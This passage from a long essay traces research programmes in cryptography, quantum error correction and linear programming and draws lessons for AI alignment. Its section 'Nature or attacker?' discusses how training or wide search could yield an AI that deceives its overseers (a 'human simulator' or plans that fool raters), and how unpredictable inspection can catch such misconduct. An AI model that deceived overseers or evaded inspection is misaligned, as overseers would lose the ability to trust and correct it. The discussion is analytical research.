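At a security level λ of 100, a single encrypted bit in the whole-number scheme would take up more than a gigabyte. Gentry estimated that one refresh would take about λ¹⁰ steps, or about λ⁶ in the lattice version, ignoring smaller factors. When he and Shai Halevi implemented the lattice version in 2011, one refresh took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the security setting.

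Later schemes slowed the growth of noise and packed many values into each encrypted number. In November 2026 the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs an open language model with 8 billion parameters on encrypted prompts. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports that the system produces about two tokens (word fragments) a second on eight NVIDIA B200 processors, whereas earlier encrypted models took minutes for each token.

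Bel-0 is still a demonstration. Belfort's *Current limitations* lists a maximum of 513 tokens for a prompt and its answer combined, and Belfiore (2026), in *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, warns that the public demo does not yet protect users' exchanges. The tutorial *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes existing systems as "far from practical deployment". Tian (2026), in *China Science Daily*, wrote that computing on encrypted data is generally more than 10,000 times slower than computing on unencrypted data. Gentry's construction removed the limit on what people can compute on encrypted data, and engineers have been reducing the slowdown ever since.

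### The case against quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written a·0 + b·1, where the numbers a and b determine how likely a measurement is to give each result. In April 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers efficiently, which would break RSA.

By May the physicist Rolf Landauer had raised what Shor (2022) remembers in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* as the one big objection. Without error correction, a computation with N steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in N. Factoring the numbers used in cryptography takes about a billion steps, and experimental physicists considered that accuracy "absolutely impossible".

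Engineers can build a reliable ordinary computer from unreliable parts by keeping several copies of every bit and replacing any copy that disagrees with the majority. Quantum mechanics seemed to forbid this. By the *no-cloning theorem*, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state, so nobody can replace a bad copy even with four good ones. The theorem also rules out saving the state of the computation and returning to it after an error. Measuring a qubit to look for the error usually destroys its combination of 0 and 1.

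Many physicists were dismissive. In 1996 Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called quantum computing "the computer scientist's dream [but] the experimenter's nightmare", as quoted in John Preskill's *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021). Isaac Chuang, who joined the field early, recalls in *Quantum Computing @ MIT* (2020) that people feared it would fail because of noise, as analogue computing largely had. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) report that most people in 1994 were "extremely skeptical". Apart from the 1996 remark, these are recollections by people who knew how the field later developed, but they agree that the doubts were about building a machine and not about Shor's algorithm itself.

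### Nine qubits for one

In 1995 Shor found a code that protects a qubit without copying it. Part of the code spreads one qubit over three, turning a·0 + b·1 into a·000 + b·111. The three qubits share a single a and b, whereas three copies would each have their own.

Suppose the middle qubit flips, which gives a·010 + b·101. The computer can measure whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. Neither pair agrees in 010 or in 101, so the measurements show that the middle qubit has flipped but reveal nothing about a or b. The computer then flips it back.

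Qubits also suffer phase errors, which turn a·0 + b·1 into a·0 − b·1. The three-qubit code makes these three times as likely, since an error on any of the qubits has the same effect. But Shor knew of an operation, now called the Hadamard transformation, that turns bit flips into phase errors and vice versa. Applying it to the code gives a three-qubit code that corrects phase errors. Shor encoded a qubit with this phase code, then encoded each of the three resulting qubits with the bit-flip code. The combined code uses nine qubits and corrects any error on one of them.

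This includes errors of any size. A qubit may be only slightly wrong, but the measurement forces it either back to the correct state or into a complete flip, which the computer can undo. Chuang called this "wild" because a quantum system seems to vary continuously and yet people can correct it.

The computer also has to make these corrections with faulty equipment. In 1996 Shor showed how to compute directly on encoded qubits while keeping an error in one qubit from spreading through its block. If each operation fails with probability e, his method allows a number of steps that grows exponentially with the fourth root of 1/e. That could be far more than 1/e steps, but the length of the computation was still limited.

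### The threshold theorem

Two groups removed the limit by applying Shor's construction repeatedly. They encoded each qubit, then encoded each qubit in the resulting code, and so on. One group was Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or. Ben-Or's coin-flipping protocol had earlier got round the impossibility of consensus.

A code that corrects one error fails only when at least two parts fail together. Suppose that each part fails with probability e, and that there are about 100 pairs of parts whose joint failure would cause harm. The encoded operation then fails with probability of about

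e′ = 100e².

The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since the real number depends on the code and the hardware. Encoding again replaces e with e′:

| Levels of encoding | Starting at 0.001 | Starting at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.0000000001 | Above 1, so certain to fail |

The threshold is e = 0.01, where 100e² equals e. Below it, each level reduces the error rate by a larger factor than the last. Above it, the extra parts introduce errors faster than the code can correct them.

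After three levels of encoding, parts that fail once in 1,000 steps give encoded operations that fail once in 10 billion. A computation of a billion steps then has about a 10% chance of failing, and a fourth level would make failure extremely unlikely. With a seven-qubit code, three levels use 7³ = 343 qubits for each encoded one, plus more for checking.

According to the threshold theorem, this works for computations of any length as long as the error rate is below a fixed value. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. Protected parts only have to meet one fixed standard of accuracy, whereas unprotected parts would, as Landauer correctly argued, have to become more accurate as computations became longer. Alexei Kitaev found another method, which uses codes based on topology. Preskill notes that the threshold theorem was established two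 and a half years after Shor's algorithm.

The theorem makes assumptions about noise, chiefly that errors on different qubits are not too strongly correlated. A 1997 review, also called *Quantum Computing*, cautioned that error correction cannot deal with every type of noise. The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued that noise in real devices will be correlated in ways that defeat error correction, and *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) still counted "a handful of prominent" sceptics. *Proof of a positive coherent-error threshold for topological quantum codes* (2026) extends the guarantee to coherent errors, which are systematic and can build up where random ones would partly cancel.

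### Experiments below the threshold

Experiments have to test whether real noise satisfies the assumptions. Most of them use a single larger code instead of encoding repeatedly. A code of distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so distances 3, 5 and 7 correct one, two and three. When the error rate of the physical parts is below the threshold, each increase of 2 in the distance divides the encoded qubit's error rate by roughly the ratio of the threshold to the parts' error rate.

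The benefit of a larger code depends heavily on how far the parts' failure rate is below the threshold. In simulations of the surface code, a widely used topological code, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of 0.7–0.8%. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, increasing the code distance from 3 to 17 reduced errors only about 15-fold.

In 2024 Google reported a surface code below the threshold on its Willow processor. The error rate fell by slightly more than half at each step from distance 3 to 7. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) describes a neutral-atom machine whose errors fell as its operators added qubits. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that logical errors fell as distance increased on an IBM processor that outside researchers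 can use over the internet.

The largest improvement so far came in October 2026 from Helios, a processor made by the company Quantinuum that uses trapped ions. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored an encoded qubit through 20 rounds of checking:

| Distance | Qubits used | Runs | Failures | Error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
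| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 0.00055 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 0.000038 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 0.000005 |

Each step reduced errors about 12-fold. If that factor persisted, distance 15 would use 337 qubits for each encoded one and bring the error rate to about 2 in 10 billion, close to what a billion steps require. This is a long extrapolation from three failures, and the table covers only storage. In tests of operations between two encoded qubits, errors fell about ninefold from distance 3 to 5, but Helios had too few qubits to test distance 7. Speed is another difficulty, and Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, considers it the main constraint now.

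Useful algorithms also need at least one operation that the simplest fault-tolerant methods can't perform. Shor's solution was to prepare a special state separately, check it and use it up in the operation. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google has now made these "magic states" on Willow with an error rate of about 1 in 10,000, about 40 times lower than before. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on encoded circuits that leading classical methods can't simulate. No quantum computer has yet run anything close to the billion steps in Landauer's objection.

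### A number to beat

Both objections were correct about computations without refreshing. With refreshing, the requirement no longer grows with the length of the computation. An encryption scheme has to be able to run its own decryption procedure and one more operation within its noise limit, and a quantum computer's parts have to fail less often than the threshold.

Researchers could then measure how far they had to go. Gentry knew that decryption needed products about 100 times longer than his scheme could handle, so he looked for a simpler way to decrypt. He could do this at his desk because he had designed the procedure himself. Physicists had to improve their hardware, and getting from the threshold theorem to Google's result took nearly three decades. From 1996 onwards, though, they could see whether better qubits were bringing them closer.

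The no-cloning theorem was a different, non-quantitative kind of objection. Better hardware could not have overcome it, but it turned out not to apply because Shor's code doesn't copy anything. An observer in 1994 could have calculated exactly how accurate unprotected parts had to be, but could not have known that such a code existed. The fixed targets appeared only after someone had found a way to refresh the data, so they were most useful for deciding whether to continue once the main idea was in place.

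In alignment, the human simulator is more like the no-cloning theorem, since a somewhat better training set doesn't bring researchers measurably closer to ruling it out. The difficulty with AI debate is more quantitative, because small errors can grow through a recursive argument.

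## When a counterexample looks artificial

People who rely on a method sometimes accept that a counterexample is correct but keep using the method because they decide that nothing like it will come up in practice. Users of the simplex method have done this since 1972, and experience has proved them right. Users of the Fiat–Shamir method did the same from 1998, but nobody showed that they were wrong until 2025.

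### The simplex method and a squashed cube

A linear program is the problem of maximizing a quantity within limits, where every formula is linear. For instance, a bakery might want the most profitable mix of bread and cakes it can make with its flour and oven time. With two products, the possible mixes form a polygon, and at least one of its corners is a best choice. With more products, they form a polyhedron in higher dimensions.

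George Dantzig's simplex method, in use since 1948, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. When several edges lead to better corners, a *pivot rule* chooses among them. Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number of steps on practical problems grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

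In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube on which the simplex method, with Dantzig's original pivot rule, visits every corner. A three-variable version asks for the largest possible x₃ under these limits:

- x₁ is between 0 and 1.
- x₂ is between x₁/4 and 1 − x₁/4.
- x₃ is between x₂/4 and 1 − x₂/4.

At each corner, every variable is at its lower or upper limit, and a step switches one variable to its other limit. Bland's rule, which is easier to follow here than Dantzig's, switches the lowest-numbered variable that makes x₃ larger:

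| Corner | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9375 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last corner is next to the first, so a rule that switched x₃ first would finish in one step. Bland's rule goes through all four corners of the floor, crosses to the ceiling, and goes through the four corners there in reverse order. Each extra variable doubles the number of corners on the path, so with n variables the path has 2ⁿ corners. With 50 variables, a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 36 years.

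Theorists later found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule. They also found other algorithms that solve every linear program in polynomial time, yet all linear programming software still includes the simplex method. Its users risked little because the method stops only when it has found a best corner. A bad case slows it down but doesn't produce a wrong answer, and users can try a different algorithm if it takes too long.

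### Blurring the worst case

For nearly thirty years, nobody had a good explanation of why bad cases were so rare. In the 1970s and 1980s theorists proved that the simplex method is fast on average for random linear programs, but real programs have a structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches:

1. An adversary chooses any linear program, scaled so that the numbers in each constraint, taken as a vector, have length at most 1.
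2. Random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ changes every number in the constraints.
3. The smoothed complexity is the largest *expected* number of steps that the adversary can force in this way.

This is the ordinary worst case when σ, the size of the noise, is zero. If σ is large, the noise outweighs the adversary's choices and the result is an average over random programs. Spielman and Teng compare it to slightly blurring a graph of running times and then finding the highest remaining peak.

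They proved that some version of the simplex method has a smoothed complexity polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n, and 1/σ. Programs that defeat this version therefore depend on fine details that a little noise destroys. Others have since improved the bound a great deal. The table shows what three of the bounds give for 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors:

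| Year | Bound on the number of steps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | d⁵⁵ × n⁸⁶ ÷ σ³⁰ | 10⁴⁸⁸ |
| 2023 | d^(13/4) × (log n)^(7/4) ÷ σ^(3/2) | 10¹⁴ |
| 2025 | d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4) ÷ σ^(1/2) | 10⁹ |

A program of this size has at most about 10¹⁴⁰ corners, so the 2001 bound was useless as a practical estimate, but it mattered because it was polynomial. Bach and Huiberts's 2025 bound is still far above the hundreds or thousands of steps users might expect. But they also proved that, under any pivot rule, some noisy programs need a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to 1/√σ, apart from a logarithmic factor. So nobody can improve the bound's dependence on σ much further in general, although the proof uses programs with vastly more constraints than any real one.

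Even so, smoothed analysis doesn't fully explain the method's success. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in most practical programs are non-zero, whereas the noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise leaves the zeros unchanged, the Klee–Minty cube is still a counterexample. Bland's rule will visit every corner even after a slight change to every non-zero number in the cube above.

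The theory also seems to predict that programs are easier to solve when their data is less precise, but software manuals recommend as much precision as possible. In one benchmark problem, changing some of a constraint's coefficients independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. Independent noise destroys the relationships between real coefficients.

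Bach and colleagues therefore studied the software first, reading textbooks, manuals and source code and interviewing developers before they chose their assumptions. They proved that a simplex method with features that good implementations share, such as small tolerances and slight perturbations of the limits, takes polynomial time in expectation. So practitioners were right to keep using the method after 1972, but for most of the time since then their evidence was its track record rather than a theory.

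### Replacing the verifier with a hash

The sum-check protocol relies on random challenges from the verifier to expose a false claim, so the prover and verifier have to interact. That is inconvenient if thousands of strangers want to check the same proof. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to remove the interaction. The prover computes each challenge itself by applying a hash function, which scrambles data into a random-looking output, to everything it has sent so far. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof.

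A dishonest prover can now try false messages until the hash produces a convenient challenge. In the small example with numbers modulo 97, that might take about a hundred attempts. With a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the search is infeasible unless the prover finds a shortcut in the hash function.

To rule out shortcuts, cryptographers usually analyse such schemes in the *random oracle model*, where every party, including the attacker, can query the same truly random function. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat–Shamir signatures are secure in this model. Engineers then replace the oracle with a real hash function, whose code everyone can read, and assume the scheme stays secure.

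Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, proved that this assumption can fail whatever the hash function is. In a simple version of their counterexample, a server is designed for a particular hash function f. When it receives a message m, it queries the oracle for the hash of m and reveals its secret key if the answer equals f(m). This almost never happens with a random oracle, but it happens every time when f replaces the oracle.

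Designers could try to avoid this by fixing the server's program first and then picking the hash function at random from a large family. Canetti and his co-authors defeated this defence by letting the message describe a function. The server compares the oracle's answer with the function's output on the same message. Nobody can write a description that predicts a random oracle, but an attacker can send the description of the real hash function. (The full construction uses short proofs of the result, because the server may not have time to compute the function.) As with the self-testing program that ruled out black-box obfuscation, an attacker who has the code can do something that an attacker who can only query an oracle cannot.

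The paper applied this idea to signatures and encryption. It called the resulting schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same fault. But the same idea can turn practically any application into one that is secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function.

In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Kalai applied a similar construction to Fiat–Shamir itself in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*. They described secure schemes for proving one's identity that Fiat–Shamir turns into insecure signature schemes, again for every hash function. These schemes were contrived too. Canetti later said that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

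### Three readings of one theorem

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi could not agree on what followed from their 1998 theorem, so each wrote a separate conclusion. Canetti called the random oracle model a bad abstraction. A proof in the model may reduce a scheme's security to a well-studied hard problem, but an attacker could break the real scheme without solving that problem. Goldreich would use the model only as a sanity check to expose bad designs, and he advised against publishing proofs in it while people misunderstood them. Halevi still preferred standards built on schemes with proofs in the model to those built on schemes without them.

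Halevi also asked why the method had worked so well, and dismissed luck as an explanation. He suggested that the schemes in use might share some protective feature that nobody had identified, or that their success might be a "mirage", with attacks still to come. A proof in the model excludes many of the easiest attacks to find, so any that remained would probably take longer to discover. He added that the mirage explanation would become less likely with every year without an attack.

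That is a reasonable rule, but how much a year without new findings should count depends on how many capable people were looking. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency, asked the cryptographer Ron Rothblum to review the announcement of a planned bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir. He was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers did not know about the contrived examples.

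### A false proof in a practical system

Rothblum then worked with Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov on an attack against proof systems based on GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's brother Guy. GKR lets a prover show that a program gives a certain output, and in the version they attacked, part of the input can be secret. Blockchains use proofs of this general kind to check computations they hand to outside computers.

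*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains the idea behind such attacks with a toy protocol. A prover chooses a program and claims to know a secret input for which the program outputs y. The verifier has a digest of the program, a short string that fixes its contents.

1. The prover sends a digest of the secret input.
2. The verifier replies with a random string r.
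3. The prover reveals the program and the input.
4. The verifier accepts if both match their digests and the program outputs either y or r.

Accepting r is harmless in a live conversation, though it looks foolish, because the prover fixes the program and the input before seeing r. Under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of what the prover has already sent, so a cheating prover can write a program that computes this hash and outputs it. The program needs its own digest to compute the hash, and the prover supplies that digest as part of the secret input. The verifier then accepts, even if no input makes the program output y.

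GKR has no such obvious loophole. Khovratovich and his colleagues found that a malicious program could compute the verifier's challenges in advance and arrange its internal values so that the places the verifier inspects look right. They could also hide this program inside a useful one. In Quanta Magazine's example, a modified homework-grading program gives every student the same mark as the original, but a student with wrong answers can use it to "prove" that those answers are correct. The attack works for any hash function, although each one needs its own malicious program.

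The researchers warned Polyhedra, a company that offered a proof system of this kind, and suggested a fix, which the company quickly adopted. The malicious program has to contain the hash function, so the fix requires programs to be less complex than the hash. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev think this is highly impractical as a general solution, because engineers want simple hashes and large programs. They also doubt that it improves security much.

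In their alternative, the prover must solve a puzzle derived from its messages before it can compute the next challenge. Solving the puzzle takes longer than running the program being checked, so the program can't compute the challenge in advance. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. Bitcoin's puzzles would not work, because a lucky guess can solve one immediately.

Arnon and Yogev tested the idea in a model where the program being checked may also query the random oracle. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir fails in this model, but their version is provably secure. They prove this only for three-message protocols, leaving longer ones for future work, and the proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the structure of a real hash function. Still, modeling the known attack is a better response than calling it artificial, because any new attack has to work differently.

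Experts disagreed about how serious the result was. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, worried more about ordinary programming errors, because users would have little reason to choose a program containing the malicious part. Canetti replied in effect that programmers constantly modify complex code and someone could slip the malicious part in. Yogev thought an attacker could use the method to steal money. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), called the new cases "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and expected no practical attacks from them.

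Canetti and Yogev have the better argument for systems in which strangers can submit programs, because an attacker can deliberately write a program that nobody would write by accident. Schneier's view is more plausible where one trusted organisation writes and audits all the code. Research has continued on both attacks and proofs. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) investigates the limits of Fiat–Shamir for another common way of encoding computations. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a machine-checked security proof for one GKR system but explicitly excludes the Fiat–Shamir step.

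Before 2025, an observer could have noticed that each new result needed fewer artificial components than the one before. The 1998 examples were schemes that nobody would build. The 2003 examples were direct attacks on Fiat–Shamir, and in 2019 another group extended the attacks to a standard way of making proofs from hash functions.

### Who chooses the input

The Klee–Minty cube is no less contrived than the malicious program. The main difference is that people who schedule aircraft or mix animal feed aren't trying to make the simplex method slow, whereas a dishonest prover wants an input that makes a false proof pass.

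Smoothed analysis makes the distinction more precise by letting an adversary choose the linear program before noise is added. A live verifier has similar protection because it sends its random challenge after the prover has committed itself. Fiat–Shamir removes this protection by letting the prover work out the challenges in advance and design a program around them. So it matters both whether the party choosing the input wants the method to fail and whether it controls the details on which the counterexample depends.

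Users also notice when the simplex method runs slowly, but a false proof under Fiat–Shamir looks exactly like a true one. Decades without a known failure in practice are therefore much better evidence for the simplex method than for Fiat–Shamir.

### Nature or attacker?

It isn't obvious which of these a trained AI model resembles. One reason to think it resembles nature is that gradient descent does not search for flaws, as Shlegeris pointed out. If an honest network and a dishonest one fit the data equally well, training may produce whichever is simpler or easier to reach from the starting point. Some failure stories also require a network to model its overseers or its own training accurately, much as the malicious program has to contain the hash function. If Turner is right that a network has no such model when its goals form, the failure in his diamond example could be as rare in practice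 as a Klee–Minty cube.

On the other hand, training can favour a model that exploits a flaw without anyone intending it, if exploiting the flaw earns a better score. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way, though the bacteria don't plan to resist. The human simulator has this advantage whenever people mislabel some of the training questions.

Search can have the same effect. Suppose one plan in 10,000 fools people into giving it the highest possible rating, and no honest plan scores as well. The chance that an AI ends up with a deceptive plan depends on how many it compares:

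| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a deceptive one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

An AI that goes from considering a handful of plans to searching widely moves from a position like the simplex user's to one like the dishonest prover's, even though its goal hasn't changed. People rewarded for winning can behave in the same way. In experiments on AI debate, human debaters found arguments whose flaw their opponents could not locate. A capable model might also look for weaknesses deliberately, and some users will once developers release it.

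If a counterexample's bad outcome scores no better than the good one and nothing is searching for it, researchers can reasonably treat the counterexample like a Klee–Minty cube and measure how often it occurs. If the bad outcome scores better, they should expect stronger training or search to make it more common. Its absence from today's models is then weak evidence about more capable ones, for the reason Halevi gave about attacks that take longer to find.

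Overseers can recover some of the live verifier's advantage by waiting until the model has acted and then choosing unpredictably which actions to inspect. This works for misconduct that people would recognise if they saw it, but not for the human simulator, whose wrong answers look right to anyone who inspects them.

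## Research programmes that stalled or failed

Most of the programmes described so far eventually reached some version of their goal, so they are a poor guide to how often persistence succeeds. In the five cases below, capable people also had reasons to continue, but their method failed, stalled or was not ready in time.

### Knapsack encryption

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes. It used the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for every case would give an efficient way to solve every problem in NP.

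Some lists are easy, though. In 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. Anyone can decode a total by repeatedly taking the largest number that fits. Merkle and Hellman disguised an easy list as a hard one:

1. The receiver chooses the secret list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, a secret modulus of 61 (more than the list's sum) and a secret multiplier of 17.
2. She multiplies each number by 17 modulo 61 and publishes the results: 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. The full scheme also shuffles them.
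3. To send 10110, someone adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 147.
4. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets 23 modulo 61. Since 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, the message is 10110.

Odlyzko writes in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that the knapsack scheme, with lists of about 100 numbers, could run more than 100 times faster than RSA. He also recalls that experts distrusted it from the start. The last binary digit of the total reveals one bit of information about the message, which a good scheme should not do. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, so the lists people actually used might be easier to solve.

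After trying for years, Adi Shamir found an attack in April 1982 that didn't require solving the knapsack problem. He noticed that multiplying a public number by 18 gives a multiple of 61 plus a small secret number, as in 34 × 18 = 10 × 61 + 2 and 51 × 18 = 15 × 61 + 3. The fractions 10/34 and 15/51 must therefore both be close to 18/61, or about 0.295. In full-sized keys, such closeness is so unusual that a handful of public numbers is usually enough to determine the fractions, and Shamir showed how to find them efficiently.

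The attacker doesn't need the original secrets, because other fractions near 0.295 work too. Multiplying by 59 modulo 200 turns the public list into 6, 9, 22, 45, 98, which is also easy, and turns 147 into 73. Since 73 = 6 + 22 + 45, the attacker reads 10110.

*Knapsack Code Broken* (dhp, 1982), a newsgroup post from the following month, reported that variants still seemed secure but that some cryptographers were asking which would be broken next. Most were broken quickly. Ernest Brickell broke the version that disguises the list with several rounds of multiplication. *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* (Odlyzko, 1984) mentions attacks on a variant designed by Ronald Graham and Shamir, and adds attacks on Shamir's fast signature scheme and two other systems.

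In *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*, Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest identified a fault shared by most of the broken knapsack systems, which was that they concealed an easy list of the original kind. Their own scheme hid a different structure, and Odlyzko's retrospective listed it among the few still unbroken. In 1998, Serge Vaudenay broke it for the suggested key sizes.

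Another kind of attack needed no hidden structure and applied to knapsacks of low density. Density is the count of numbers in the list divided by their length in bits. The attacker constructs a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which the message corresponds to an unusually short vector. The first such attacks worked for densities below about 0.65. A co-author of a later improvement, posting to a mailing list as bal (1993), put the new limit at about 0.94. Merkle and Hellman's scheme, with 100 numbers of 200 bits each, had a density of 0.5. Designers had little room to raise the density, because above 1 two messages can have the same total. The limits assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector in a lattice. Nobody can do this efficiently in general, but in practice the available algorithms performed far better than their guarantees.

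Designers continued because knapsacks were fast and because they wanted an alternative in case someone learned to factor large numbers. Both were good reasons to want a secure knapsack scheme, but neither was evidence that one existed. *Knapsack Cryptosystems* (Lai, 2001) surveys more than twenty years of proposals. As with the patched multilinear maps, the repairs brought designers no closer to proving a scheme secure. The most useful result was experience with lattice algorithms, which cryptographers still use to test new schemes.

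### The break of SIDH

The designers of supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH) had much less warning than the knapsack designers. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH in 2011 as a way for two people to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer could not find. It uses elliptic curves and maps between them called isogenies. These form a huge network, with curves as its points and simple isogenies as its links. Each person takes a secret walk from a public starting curve and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Finding a walk from its two ends seems very hard.

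To reach a shared key, each person then repeats their own walk from the other's final curve. They can do this only if both also publish where their walks send certain points of the starting curve. Cryptographers knew this extra information might be a weakness. In 2017 Christophe Petit used it to break some unbalanced variants, but his attack did not work on SIDH itself.

In 2021, ten years after the cryptographic scheme SIDH was introduced, Craig Costello published *The Case for SIKE*. SIKE was the version of SIDH that its designers had submitted to NIST, the US standards agency. Costello argued that the underlying mathematical problem had come to look harder over the decade, and announced prizes of $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two small versions of SIKE. NIST chose SIKE for a further round of study in July 2022, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it before the end of the month.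 In about an hour on a single processor core, their program recovered a key for the smallest version proposed to NIST.

The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Roughly, an attacker guesses the next part of the secret walk, uses the extra points to join two curves into a surface, and follows a map out of that surface. The result splits back into two curves only when the guess is right. Damien Robert soon extended the attack to every starting curve. Jao said afterwards that mathematicians had published a great deal that cryptographers, himself included, did not understand well enough.

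Costello's decade of evidence was mostly about the problem of finding a walk given only its two endpoints, which nobody has solved. Attackers on SIDH also had the extra points, so the evidence applied to a harder problem than the one they needed to solve. Researchers have since proposed versions that disguise the points, but these need much larger keys and run more slowly.

The attack broke SIDH but left most of what its researchers knew about isogenies intact, and it gave them a new tool. The attack efficiently reconstructs an isogeny from its effect on a few points, so designers can use that information as a compact description of the isogeny. SQIsign, a signature scheme from 2020, had survived because it never published how its secret isogeny acts on such points. In 2023 Pierrick Dartois and colleagues used the attack's mathematics to design SQIsignHD, a variant with simpler and faster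 signing, and later versions of SQIsign adopted related methods.

### Quantum bit commitment

Research on quantum bit commitment ran into a proof that every scheme of its kind must fail, whereas attacks ended the two encryption schemes without ruling out every related scheme. In bit commitment, Alice commits to a bit that Bob must not be able to read early and that she must not be able to change, as if she had locked a prediction in a safe, given Bob the safe and kept the key. If they exchange only ordinary messages, security depends on assuming that some computational problem is hard to solve. Physicists hoped that quantum mechanics could guarantee security without such an assumption, since it already offered a way to share secret keys.

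In 1984, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard described a simple protocol for committing to a bit, and a way to cheat it. To commit to 0, Alice sends Bob a qubit in state 0 or state 1, chosen at random. To commit to 1, she sends one of two equal combinations of those states, also chosen at random. No measurement tells Bob which bit she chose. Later she announces the state she sent, and he measures the qubit to check. A dishonest Alice instead sends one half of an entangled pair and keeps the other. She picks her bit only when she opens the commitment, then measures her half in the way that matches it. The result tells her which state to announce.

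In 1993 Brassard and three colleagues published a more elaborate protocol in *A Quantum Bit Commitment Scheme Provably Unbreakable by Both Parties*. Other researchers built further protocols on it before Dominic Mayers found a flaw in the proof. In 1997 Mayers and, independently, Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau published proofs that no protocol of this kind can work.

Their argument generalises the 1984 cheat. Alice can postpone all her random choices and measurements by keeping them in quantum form. If Bob can't tell the two commitments apart, his part of the shared quantum state is the same for both, and Alice can always turn a commitment to 0 into a commitment to 1 by operating on her part alone. If Bob can tell them apart only slightly, Alice can still cheat with a high chance of success. Hiding the bit better from Bob therefore makes it easier for Alice to change.

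Some researchers looked for protocols that the proof did not cover. Horace Yuen argued for years that such protocols could exist, and in 2007 Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and colleagues published a longer proof that covered a much wider class. Dropping a condition did work, as with the theorem about consensus. The impossibility proof does not take into account where the parties are, and in 1999 Adrian Kent showed how to get around it by using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

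In a simple later version, Alice and Bob each have agents at two distant sites, and Alice's agents share a secret random string *a*. Bob's agent at the first site sends a random string *b*. Alice's agent replies with *a* to commit to 0, or with *a* and *b* added bit by bit to commit to 1. To open the commitment, her agent at the second site reveals *a*. To change the bit, that agent would need to know *b*, which cannot reach the second site in time.

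The protection lasts only until a signal could travel between the sites. In 2013 a team with agents in Geneva and Singapore kept a commitment going for 15 milliseconds. In 2016 another team kept one going for 24 hours by using repeated rounds between sites 7 kilometres apart. That is an achievement, but it requires trusted agents, precise timing and constant communication. The theorem ended the original hope that two people could do without such arrangements by exchanging quantum messages.

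### Geometric complexity theory

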